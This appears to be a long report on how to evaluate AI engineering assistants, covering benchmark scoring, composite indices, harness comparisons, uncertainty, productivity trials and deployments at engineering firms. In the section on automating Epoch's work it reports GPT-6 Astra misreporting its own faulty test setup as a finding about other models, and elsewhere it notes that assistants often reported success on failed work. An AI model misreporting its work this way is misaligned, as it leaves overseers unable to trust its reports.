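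An agent passes a task only if its code beats the authors' code on every measure and every hidden workload. Claude Opus 5.5, in the harness Claude Code, did so on 28 of the 48 tasks, or 58%. Two Gemini models passed 26 each, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 24 and GPT-6 Astra 22, while none of the other 15 models passed more than 11. In the original evaluation, there were 16 tasks that none of the 12 agents passed. On a task about retrieving data without revealing which item the user wants, an agent passed with a redesign that made the lookups 27% smaller.

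An agent passes a task only if its code beats the authors' code in every tested respect. On a database task with 24 test articles, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best overall score of any agent but failed because its code did worse than the authors' code on two articles. The authors' code could not pass either, because passing requires doing better than that code. A score of 58% therefore means that the agent met this standard on 58% of the tasks, not that it reached 58% of the human level.

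The agents had some help that the original researchers lacked. Every task comes with proof that a working solution exists, and the surrounding code shows what the missing part receives and must return. The researchers had to come up with the idea and persuade reviewers that it was new and worked well enough. They had no particular reason to spend another week making it faster. The models may also have read the papers, or later papers that improved on them, during training. The Berkeley team keeps more than 100 further tasks private to guard against training on the public ones, but if these also come from published papers, a model may still know the original research.

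Faisal concludes that the agents already work at the level of researchers on this kind of task. The pass counts can't establish that, because no researcher attempted the tasks under the same rules. A direct test would be affordable. Having one researcher in the right field spend five hours on each of the 48 tasks would take 240 hours and cost $24,000 at $100 an hour, compared with about $1,400 for a full run of Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers might well find it easier to beat a published result than to produce one, and might pass a good share of the tasks.

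## What composite scores hide when they rank assistants

To rank assistants, testers have to turn many results into one number for each assistant. They choose which results to include, how to put them on a common scale, how much weight to give each and how to combine them. Any of these choices can change which assistant comes first, even when the task results stay the same.

PLE's composite score weights its 85 tasks equally. Because 30 of them are mechanical and 10 are structural, mechanical engineering counts three times as much as structural engineering. A firm that does mostly structural work would need different weights.

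### When good paperwork makes up for an unsafe design

Suppose a tester gives two designs marks out of 100 for each of safety, cost and documentation. The table shows four ways to combine the marks. The last column uses a gate, which gives a design a score of zero if its safety mark is below 90.

| Design | Safety | Cost | Documentation | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | Mean with gate |
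|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 95 | 100 | 75 | 66 | 30 | 0 |
| B | 95 | 60 | 55 | 70 | 68 | 55 | 70 |

Design A is unsafe but has a higher arithmetic mean than B, because it scores 80 points more on cost and documentation combined and only 65 fewer on safety. B overtakes A if safety counts for more than about 38% of the total, but even at 50%, A still scores 64. The geometric mean penalizes uneven marks more and puts B slightly ahead. The minimum and the gate both put B far ahead.

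The minimum and the gate have drawbacks too. The minimum depends on one measurement, and measurement error tends to lower it. If an assistant's true score is 50 in each of four disciplines, and each measured score has a standard error of 5 points, the lowest of the four will average about 45. A gate gives a design that narrowly fails the same zero as one that fails badly, as with PLE's ceiling layouts.

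PLE's scoring formula includes a gate for most of its design tasks, but the final score is an average over tasks, so a good memo in one task can make up for an unsafe cable schedule in another. A firm that would keep the memo and reject the schedule may find this acceptable, but the average does not show how many schedules the firm would have to reject.

A component's weight can also differ from its influence on the ranking. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) describes a benchmark from the newsletter SemiAnalysis that covers 11 domains, including hardware and chip design. The finance and legal tasks are so hard that nearly every model scores zero on them, so they lower every model's total but hardly affect the ranking. If all 11 domains had equal weight, dropping these two would raise the best model's score from 12% to almost 15% without any change in its ability.

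Kan and colleagues also publish a ranking that excludes cybersecurity, biology and alignment, because safety filters sometimes block models' work in those domains. For an engineering firm, the results by domain are more useful than either total. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best model in both hardware design and chip design. Later that month, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, but judged it bad at software engineering.

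### PLE's leaders and their costs

The table below shows some of PLE's leading combinations of model and harness, plus a much cheaper one. The costs are averages per task at list prices.

| Model | Harness | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 50.6% | $17.18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenHands | 49.9% | $14.82 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Codex | 49.3% | $35.15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 48.3% | $9.15 |
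| Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenCode | 47.4% | $12.53 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Pi | 47.3% | $13.33 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Code | 43.2% | $8.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Code | 28.2% | $2.55 |

GPT-6 Astra ranks second among models but sixth among combinations of model and harness, because Claude Opus 5.5 scores higher in five different harnesses. Ranking each model by its best harness also favours models that ran in several. Claude Opus 5.5 ran in seven and GPT-6 Astra only in Codex. Claude Opus 5.5 averages 48.8% across its seven harnesses, half a point above GPT-6 Astra, and leads by one point in Codex, the only harness that ran both. However, a buyer can choose the harness, so the 2.3-point gap between the two models' best combinations is also relevant.

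Whether those 2.3 points are worth an extra $8 per task depends on the work. At $100 an hour, $8 pays for about five minutes of an engineer's time, so the more expensive assistant is the better buy if it saves more than five minutes of corrections per task.

Han and colleagues compare score and cost with a performance-cost frontier, which keeps a combination only if no other one scores higher for less money. Five of the eight combinations in the table remain. Claude Opus 5.5 in Codex drops out because the same model scores higher in Claude Code and OpenHands for less than half the price. The OpenCode and Pi combinations drop out because GPT-6 Astra scores higher for less money. Dividing score by cost would be a poor alternative, because an assistant that scored 6% for $0.20 would get 30 points per dollar, compared with 2.9 for the leader, even though its work would be nearly useless.

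These results date from October 2026 and do not include the newer models GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, now hosts a PLE leaderboard. *Evaluating agents entirely on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) describes running six open models on the benchmark, including Tencent's Hy4, which Han and colleagues had not tested. Anyone who quotes a rank should give its date and say whether it covers all 85 tasks or only the 29 public ones.

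### Which harness should a mechanical firm choose?

Harnesses rank differently across disciplines even when they run the same model. The next table shows Claude Opus 5.5's scores in percent, with the number of tasks in brackets.

| Harness | All (85) | Electrical (27) | Civil (18) | Mechanical (30) | Structural (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 50.6 | 50.7 | 69.9 | 40.5 | 46.6 |
| OpenHands | 49.9 | 50.6 | 67.0 | 40.2 | 46.6 |
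| Codex | 49.3 | 53.1 | 67.8 | 36.6 | 43.8 |
| Hermes | 48.6 | 51.9 | 65.1 | 38.4 | 40.8 |
| Antigravity | 48.4 | 49.5 | 62.1 | 41.4 | 41.6 |
| OpenCode | 47.4 | 47.9 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 44.4 |
| Pi | 47.3 | 46.7 | 60.7 | 40.5 | 45.0 |

Codex is third overall, but it is the best harness for electrical tasks and the worst for mechanical ones. A firm that does only electrical and mechanical work would get a higher average from Codex than from Claude Code if more than about 62% of its work were electrical. This is called a rank reversal, and it happens only if the new weights shift enough towards the work at which the lower-ranked assistant is better. Giving the four disciplines equal weight, for example, doesn't change the order of the seven harnesses.

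A mechanical engineering firm should start from the mechanical column, where Pi, last overall, ties with Claude Code. More than half of Pi's overall deficit against Claude Code comes from the 18 civil tasks, which don't matter to such a firm.

Antigravity is first in that column, but Pi, Claude Code and OpenHands are all within 1.2 points of it. With scores that close, the firm should choose on other differences. OpenHands would be a sensible first choice for a trial because it costs less per task than Claude Code, and only 6 of its 255 runs scored zero, compared with 11 for Claude Code and 16 for Pi. The firm should also check that PLE's mechanical tasks resemble its own. One of them is to choose cooling equipment, pumps and pipes for a building, and a score on that task is a poor guide to how well an assistant designs gearboxes.

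The best harness also varies with the model. OpenHands is the second-best harness for Claude Opus 5.5 and by far the worst for Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 4 Argon scores 2.4 points higher than Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code but 10.8 points lower in OpenHands. These are extreme cases, and the choice of model usually matters much more than the choice of harness. The best and worst harnesses for a typical model are 3 points apart, while the best and worst models are 50 points apart.

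Harnesses can matter more on other benchmarks. *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a Korean summary of a guide to testing AI agents, describes an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.1 in which accuracy fell by up to 29.9 percentage points when the same OpenAI model ran in another harness instead of Codex. The gap shrank when the agents had more time, which suggests that the second harness was slow and that the model could have solved many of the tasks it failed.

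Settings inside the harness, such as reasoning effort, can also affect scores. Narayanan (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, with different harnesses. In most comparisons, more reasoning effort made the agents less accurate. Han and colleagues ran every model at its highest reasoning setting, so some models might have done better and cost less at a lower one. However, the 2025 result may not hold for current models.

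### Runs, tasks and judges

PLE's scores are uncertain because assistants vary from run to run, another set of tasks would give different results, and another judge might mark differently. A single margin of error seldom covers all three sources of uncertainty.

Of the things a composite score hides, variation between runs is the easiest to measure. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code averaged 52.0%, 49.3% and 50.6% on its three passes through the tasks. Across the model's seven harnesses, the standard deviation between passes was 0.3 to 1.8 points, so another three passes could reverse Claude Code's 0.7-point lead over OpenHands. Scores on single tasks vary far more. For each task and harness, the best and worst of three runs were 15.4 points apart on average, and in 105 of 595 cases they were at least 30 points apart.

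Rerunning the same 85 tasks does not show how an assistant would score on different tasks. If the task scores had a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of the mean would be 30/√85, or about 3.3 points, and a 95% interval would extend about 6.4 points in either direction. For the ten structural tasks alone, the standard error would be 9.5 points. The true figures may well be higher, because many tasks share project folders and so are not fully independent.

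This does not make every gap under six points meaningless, because all the assistants attempted the same tasks. Suppose one assistant scores 20, 50 and 80 on three tasks and another scores 17, 45 and 76. Each assistant's scores vary widely, but the gap is always between 3 and 5 points. A paired comparison uses these gaps, so the difficulty of the tasks largely cancels out. If both assistants' scores have a standard deviation *σ*, and *ρ* is the correlation between them across *n* tasks, the standard error of the average gap is

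*σ*√(2(1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

With *σ* at 30, *n* at 85 and a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points. It would be 4.6 points if the two assistants were tested on separate sets of 85 tasks. On these assumed figures, Claude Opus 5.5's lead of 2.3 points over GPT-6 Astra is suggestive but could still be due to the choice of tasks. Its lead of 7.4 points over Gemini 4 Argon would be convincing even with a correlation of 0.7.

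The same reasoning applies to Codex's weak result on mechanical tasks. If its gap to Antigravity varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average over 30 tasks would have a standard error of 2.7 points. The observed gap of 4.8 points is less than twice that, and it is the largest gap among the 21 possible pairs of harnesses. Codex may really be worse at mechanical work, but the evidence is weaker than its last place suggests.

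Some leaderboards print intervals beside the scores. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5% ± 4.7 on tasks from banking, law and consulting, and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 73.5% ± 4.9. The intervals overlap, but a paired comparison could still find a reliable difference between the models. Readers can make that comparison only if they have both models' results for each task.

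More runs or tasks do not average out a judge's leniency. When Gemini 4 Argon replaced Claude Opus 5.5 as PLE's judge, Codex and Hermes swapped places, so Codex's third place depends partly on the choice of judge. The rest of the order changed little. Similarly, better grading models slightly raised scores on Artificial Analysis's index in August but left the rankings largely unchanged (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

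### Estimating ability and difficulty together

A plain average is misleading when assistants have attempted different tasks, since 60% on hard tasks may be better than 80% on easy ones. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, deals with this by estimating people's ability and the difficulty of the questions together. In a common version, the chance of success is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

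Here *θ* is the ability of the person or assistant and *b* is the difficulty of the task, both on the same scale. The slope *a* determines how sharply the task separates stronger performers from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. If *a* is 1, an assistant one unit above the task's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and an assistant two units below it succeeds 12% of the time.

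*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies the same curve to whole benchmarks, with a model's average score in place of the chance of success. Suppose model X scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 50% on a medium one, and all slopes are 1. The medium benchmark is then two units harder than the easy one. Model Y wasn't tested on the easy benchmark, but it scores 73% on the medium one, so it is one unit better than X. If Y scores 27% on a hard benchmark, that benchmark is one unit above Y and two above X. The curve therefore predicts that X, which wasn't tested on the hard benchmark, would score about 12% on it. These comparisons are possible because both models have scores on the medium benchmark.

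A program adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer because those results overlapped too little with the other models' results.

The method assumes that a single ability explains all the results. If Claude Opus 5.5 had more of this ability in Codex than in Claude Code, it should do better in Codex on both electrical and mechanical tasks. In PLE, it does better in Codex on one type of task and worse on the other. Under this assumption, that pattern can only be chance, but a firm might find it the most useful result in the table.

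Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is false but use it because it is simple. They found that Claude models did better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one involving images, while some Gemini models showed the reverse. Even so, one number predicted most scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it explained about 81% of the variation.

### Two general indices

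The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, uses this method with regularly updated data. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scale has no maximum, and scores are meaningful only relative to each other. Benchmarks on which a model gets near 0% or 100% contribute little to its ECI score, because a wide range of abilities would give almost the same result.

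A model's ECI can hide large differences between its benchmark scores. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini at medium reasoning effort has an ECI of about 142, but it scored 78% on one mathematics benchmark and 19% on a harder one. The overall ranking can also differ from the ranking in a particular field. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall ECIs of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but on software engineering benchmarks alone, Claude Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164.

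The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a simpler composite that averages four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general ability), according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In a guide to the index, Raschka counts nine tests in version 5.0 and shows how much the total can hide with the example of Mistral Large 4, which scores 26.0 overall but 40.6 in knowledge work and 13.0 in science.

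People set the weights in the Artificial Analysis index, so anyone can see them and disagree. In the ECI, each benchmark's influence depends on the statistical fit and on which benchmarks Epoch AI includes. If Epoch AI split one benchmark into two similar halves, its results would count about twice as much, without any new data. Ho and colleagues think their collection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so the index does too. The ECI can handle missing results, whereas a weighted average normally needs a score for every component. But a model's ECI can change when other models are tested, even if its own results stay the same.

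Errors in a test carry over into both indices when they include it. Ansari and colleagues audited physics questions and found many wrong answer keys, and they note that some of the benchmarks they examined are part of the Artificial Analysis index. If a faulty test had a weight of 10% and underrated a model by 30 points, the index would underrate the model by 3 points. Strong models might all lose about the same amount. Their order would then stay the same, but the index would understate how close they are to a perfect score.

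Neither index has a category for engineering physical things. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* offers a better approach for a firm. It describes separate indices for fields such as law, medicine and finance, and weights each capability by how often it appears in real tasks in that field. A mechanical engineering firm could set its own weights the same way, using a list of last year's jobs.

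### Where an engineer would stand

A human engineer can be placed on such a scale, as a level for models to pass, only if the engineer has attempted some of the same tasks as the models. Without shared tasks, there is no way to put the engineer's results and the models' on the same scale.

The engineer also has to attempt enough of these tasks. Suppose the difficulties are already known, all slopes are 1, and the engineer has about an even chance on each task. After four tasks, the standard error of the engineer's estimated ability is 1 unit, and the 95% interval for their chance of success on a similar task runs from about 12% to 88%. After 20 tasks, it runs from about 29% to 71%. If an engineer passed all 20, their ability would be above the difficulty of most of the tasks, but the results would not show how far above.

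The assumption of a single ability probably also fits people less well than AI models, because engineers specialise. A structural engineer who did only PLE's ten structural tasks might get a high ability estimate, and the formula would then predict good results on cable schedules they had never learned to produce.

A high ECI score does not show that a model meets an employer's requirements. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

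### What to publish beside the total

Composite scores are still useful. Few people have time to compare 14 models on 85 tasks, and the average is much steadier than the result on any one task. An index can also predict results outside its own data. Ho and colleagues found that their ability estimates explained 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

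A composite built from old and new benchmarks can also track progress for longer than any single benchmark. Early models all score zero on a hard test and recent ones all score close to 100% on an easy test, but a scale that links the two can compare every generation. Ho and colleagues estimate that the speed of progress roughly doubled around April 2024.

Conclusions about the speed of progress need more caution than rankings do. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the distances on a composite scale come from the statistical model's assumptions, much as with IQ, and that the apparent acceleration may be an artefact of measurement. Ho and colleagues' own simulations partly support this worry. When they generated data without acceleration, their method still reported it 38% of the time on average.

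A tester who publishes a composite score for engineering assistants should print several other things beside it:

- the score and number of tasks for each discipline, with the weights
- the share of designs that met every hard constraint
- the harness, the reasoning setting and the cost per task
- the variation between runs, the uncertainty from the choice of tasks and the effect of changing the judge
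- the result of every assistant on every task, under a code name if the task is private

The last item would be the most valuable, because it would let a firm apply its own weights and make paired comparisons. Han and colleagues publish much of the rest, including the breakdown by discipline for Claude Opus 5.5. They give only overall scores for the other 13 models, so a mechanical engineering firm cannot tell whether GPT-6 Astra, which costs about half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, is better or worse at mechanical work.

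A report should also give the reasons for failure alongside the total score. Across all of PLE's combinations, 23.2% of runs scored zero. About a quarter of these produced no deliverable that could be marked, while 70% produced files that earned no points. The Korean summary of Hugging Face's guide describes a model that failed 13 runs of a task about fitting curves to laboratory measurements. The results file was missing in 11 of those runs, and the fit was wrong in the other two. A developer might fix the missing files with a small change to the harness, but improving a model that fits curves badly would take more work.

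## From a higher score to a claim about engineering work

Suppose an assistant scores 78 on a set of building-design tasks and a group of engineers scores 70. Anyone who concludes that the assistant can do an engineer's job is relying on five premises:

1. The scores are right.
2. The tasks represent the job.
3. The people represent the profession.
4. The test conditions match practice.
5. The job is the sum of tasks like these.

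Even if each of the five premises independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about one in three.

### Objections and replies

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), a benchmark of whole freelance projects, shows how inaccurate a score can be. Its developers built a judge model and tuned it until its overall acceptance rate matched that of human graders on four older AI systems. The judge was far too lenient on newer models, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people accepted 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so its scores are good enough for comparing models with one another but not with engineers, because leniency towards AI work raises only the AI's score. Marking can also be too harsh, as the physics audit showed. Both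 kinds of error would be caught if engineers marked a sample of the AI's and the engineers' work without knowing whose it was.

Benchmark tasks never cover a whole job. Mercor counts 924 of 18,797 tasks in US occupations as covered by its list of benchmarks, or about 5%. Professional exams also sample only a small part of a job, but they work for people because people's skills tend to go together. An engineer who sizes cables well in an exam can usually also read a drawing. AI models' skills are more uneven, so an untested task is a bigger risk with a model than with a person. On RLI, models' success rate did not fall on projects that took people longer. The models finished some work in minutes that would take a person hours, but failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music.

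The people in a test may differ from the engineers whose jobs are in question. RLI's projects cost clients a little over $20 per hour of work, far less than the $100 an hour assumed here for an engineer. A comparison with the freelancers who did those projects is enough for a client who would otherwise have hired one of them, but it doesn't help a hospital that needs a licensed structural engineer.

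Test conditions usually leave out colleagues and company standards, which puts engineers at a disadvantage. The assistant can be at a disadvantage too, because in practice a firm can adapt its documents and software to it. In *DUCTILE*, a study at an aerospace manufacturer, Pradas Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson (2026) gave an AI agent access to the company's written design practice. The documents lacked steps that experienced engineers supplied from memory, so the researchers had to add them. A test under normal working conditions may therefore need a good deal of preparation to measure what the assistant can do.

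The last premise fails if errors build up between linked tasks, as they do between the many constraints on a single design. Engineers limit the damage because they often notice earlier mistakes at a later step. The best reply is that a firm doesn't need a machine that does one person's whole job. If an assistant took over a third of the work of six engineers, four could do the rest. This assumes that the work can be divided freely and that checking the assistant's work takes no time.

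### Four claims and the studies they need

"As good as an engineer" can mean several things, and each needs its own kind of study.

| Claim | Study that would support it |
|---|---|
| Better on these tasks | Several engineers and the assistant do the same tasks under stated conditions, and graders mark the results blind |
| Reliable on tasks of this kind | The assistant does a large random sample of new tasks of one defined kind, and testers count the serious failures |
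| Useful to an engineer | Engineers do real jobs, a coin toss decides which jobs they may use the assistant for, and testers measure the time until a colleague accepts the result |
| Able to replace an engineer | In some teams, chosen at random, the assistant takes over one post for months, and testers compare finished projects, total cost and later faults with those of the other teams |

These claims are more independent than they look. An assistant can produce worse designs than an engineer and still be useful for first drafts, or produce better designs on average and be useless because checking its work takes as long as doing the work without it. Studies like GDPval and the Buildrix pilot address only the first claim, and imperfectly.

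### Randomised trials with software developers

The best-known trial of usefulness comes from software. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When allowed to use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

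The effect is

*S* = (mean time with AI allowed / mean time without AI) − 1

so a negative value means that AI saved time. The developers forecast an *S* of −24%, and after the study they believed it had been −20%. The measured value was +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. A job that would have taken two hours without AI took about 2 hours 23 minutes with it, while the developers thought it had taken about 1 hour 36 minutes. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted even larger savings than the developers.

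The design has an advantage over studies that count lines of code because the developers defined each task before the coin toss, so AI could not improve the result by producing longer code or splitting one job into three. However, the developers reported their own times, and only 44% of them had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers who know a large project thoroughly may have less to gain from a tool without that knowledge.

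These results came from early-2025 models, and a follow-up suggests that the effect of AI has since changed. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI now shortened tasks by 18% for the ten developers who had taken part before (interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the 47 new recruits (interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer), and both intervals include zero.

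METR considers even these results unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of doing them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI saves 10% of the time on seven and 80% on the other three. The overall saving is 31%, but if the developer holds back those three, the trial will measure only 10%. METR concludes that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much more.

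Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's impressions. In May, METR (2026) reported that respondents thought AI had raised the value of their work by 30% in March 2025 and doubled it by March 2026. Becker and colleagues were measuring a slowdown around March 2025. The two studies used different groups and measures, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a reason to discount the reported doubling. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup.

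A newer design gives everyone the same task and some AI help. In the pilot behind METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, and the testers randomly assigned them Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design prevents participants from holding back tasks and doesn't require anyone to give up AI. But the figure compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either one helps compared with working without AI.

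Researchers could run the same kind of trial with engineers who work on physical things. Pradas Gómez and colleagues propose one as future work, in which practising engineers would do tasks with and without an agent while researchers record accuracy, time and the engineers' confidence in the result. Such a trial would be expensive. In Becker and colleagues' study, developers worked roughly 490 hours at $150 an hour, or about $74,000, and the confidence interval was still 37 points wide. Halving that width would take around four times as many tasks.

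### When drafts pile up at the reviewer's desk

Finishing tasks faster doesn't necessarily mean finishing more projects. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (2026) summarises a study of 100,000 software developers by economists at MIT and the Wharton School. AI agents that worked alongside developers raised the number of lines of code by 741% and proposed changes by 65%, but released versions by only 20%. The productivity gain a company can truthfully report therefore depends on which of these it counts.

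Reviewing seems to be one of the obstacles. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. An engineering office could run into the same limit. If its designers draft 20 cable schedules a week and its reviewer can check 25, an assistant that triples the number of drafts raises the office's output by 25%. The office could hire more reviewers, but they would need enough experience to do the job.

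### Whole projects instead of single tasks

RLI avoids some of these problems by testing agents on complete commissions. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 real projects in 23 freelance fields, including architecture and computer-aided design, that represent over 6,000 hours of professional work. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and people compare its deliverable with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge that a paying client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's.

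When RLI was released in October 2025, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects. In the latest published results, Claude Fable 5 automates 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. In July, 凤凰网 reported 16.1% for Fable 5, which had then attempted only 218 of the projects. Both better models and better conditions contributed to the higher rates. Each agent could work for up to 24 hours, and a second agent criticised its deliverables before it submitted them. Fable 5's budget was $150 per project, three times that of the others. The results don't cover newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which may well do better.

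One of the projects is close to building design. The client wanted a dimensioned floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a scanned plan, photographs and measurements. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A grader who looked only at the picture would have missed the model's flaws. Fable 5's floor plan and model were much better, but the Center for AI Safety judged that a client would still not accept them as finished.

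RLI's 15.8% and the best model's roughly 74% on GDPval both count ties in the model's favour. The two benchmarks used different models, graders and standards of acceptance, but the gap is also consistent with a difference in the work. GDPval's tasks are mostly documents that a professional can produce in hours, while RLI's projects often combine several kinds of file and take people 28.9 hours on average. RLI is therefore stronger evidence on whether AI can take over drawing work from freelancers, although its overall rate also covers music and animation.

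Partial success on real work can have little value until somebody completes it. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the two best models met 65% of the criteria on the research group's own tasks, yet a manager would have rejected every deliverable or sent it back for revision. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported the failures as a finding about those models. An engineer could make the same mistake by treating an error in a simulation's setup as a property of the beam. But Hong and colleagues also removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Assistants may often replace human work this way, one small task at a time, long before they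 can do a whole job.

### Assistants at work in engineering firms

The aerospace study took place at GKN Aerospace in Sweden, which makes a structure at the rear of jet engines. The engine's manufacturer sends new loads whenever a neighbouring part changes, and GKN's engineers must prepare them for a strength calculation. Pradas Gómez and colleagues included four changes that an ordinary script would not handle correctly. The file had a new format, some points had new names, the units were imperial instead of metric, and a separate instruction required multiplying all forces in one direction by 1.04. The last two are especially dangerous because the calculation still runs if they are missed. If a program reads pounds of force as newtons, every load is about 4.4 times too small.

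The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the scripts and decided on the steps, but verified engineering software did the calculations. Two engineers tried it. One approved the agent's plan and checked the files at the end, while the other asked for one step at a time and checked each result. Both got the same correct loads. In a longer version without an engineer, the agent was correct in all ten runs. When the researchers told it to stop if the inputs didn't match the written procedure, it stopped every time. This is encouraging because assistants in other tests often reported success on work they had failed.

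The ten runs repeated one scenario, and the researchers had already fixed failures during development, partly by moving to larger models. The result therefore supports a claim only about this job in this set-up. The study also can't show whether the agent saves time, because it had only two engineers and no comparison group working without the agent.

During development, the researchers noticed that they were becoming less careful. They felt tempted to accept the agent's conclusion before reading how it had reached it, especially once a second AI agent had approved it. They also warn that engineers may lose the satisfying parts of their work and be left with a tiring supervisory role. For this they cite evidence from software engineers, and they did not measure fatigue at GKN. However, checking each step helped the second engineer learn the task.

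Companies describe their own deployments more confidently, and their accounts are harder to check. In a January 2026 commentary in Fortune, the chief executive of P-1 AI and the chief digital officer of Daikin Applied Americas, which makes cooling equipment, describe a pilot of P-1 AI's assistant Archie. They state that such agents can already perform at the level of a junior engineer and that a skills test can measure the agent alongside human engineers, but they give no test results. They also advise that a human engineer review and sign off every design the AI produces, which is sensible but limits how independently the assistant can work.

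A P-1 AI manager makes a larger claim in Machine Design's *Engineering Bandwidth and the Next Industrial Renaissance*. A team of six engineers at an unnamed maker of data-centre chillers would normally spend nearly two years on dozens of product variants. According to the article, an AI engineer shortens design and validation cycles from months to weeks. The article also says repetitive work takes 40 to 60% of engineers' time. Removing all of it would make the work 1.7 to 2.5 times as fast, but going from months to weeks suggests about four times. The rest of the speedup would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from no longer modelling variants that nobody builds. The customer's records from before and after the change would show whether it did.

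### How many clean trials are enough?

An average score can hide the failures that matter most. Suppose an assistant's designs average 90 marks and engineers' designs average 85, but one in 200 of the assistant's designs could injure somebody, compared with one in 2,000 of the engineers'. An office that issues 400 designs a year would issue two dangerous ones a year using the assistant, compared with one every five years using engineers. In a benchmark with 85 tasks, probably neither the assistant nor the engineers would produce a dangerous design.

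If an assistant fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance that it completes *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To rule out a failure rate of *p* or more at 95% confidence, a tester needs enough trials without a failure to bring this chance below 5%. For a rate of 1%, that means 0.99^*n* < 0.05, which requires at least 299 trials, all without a failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
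|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For small failure rates, the number of clean runs needed to rule out a rate of *p* is about 3/*p*. Pradas Gómez and colleagues use the first three rows and compare them with how aerospace engineers qualify materials. They recommend at least ten repetitions before deployment, and more for critical work. Ten clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 26%, so ten is a low minimum for anything that can hurt people.

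A single failure among the trials raises the number needed for the 1% bound from 299 to 473. The trials also have to be distinct jobs of the kind the assistant will do, because repeating one cable schedule 299 times tests only that schedule. If reviewers miss half of the failures, 299 trials with no reported failures support a bound of about 2% instead of 1%. At $300 to check a schedule, the figure used in the earlier cost example, the reviews alone would cost about $90,000.

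The count also starts again after any change to the model, the instructions, the tools or the written procedure, because Pradas Gómez and colleagues require a new evaluation each time. A firm that wants the newest model every few months would have to keep paying for these trials, or rely on a program that can check the results automatically.

### Errors that every copy shares

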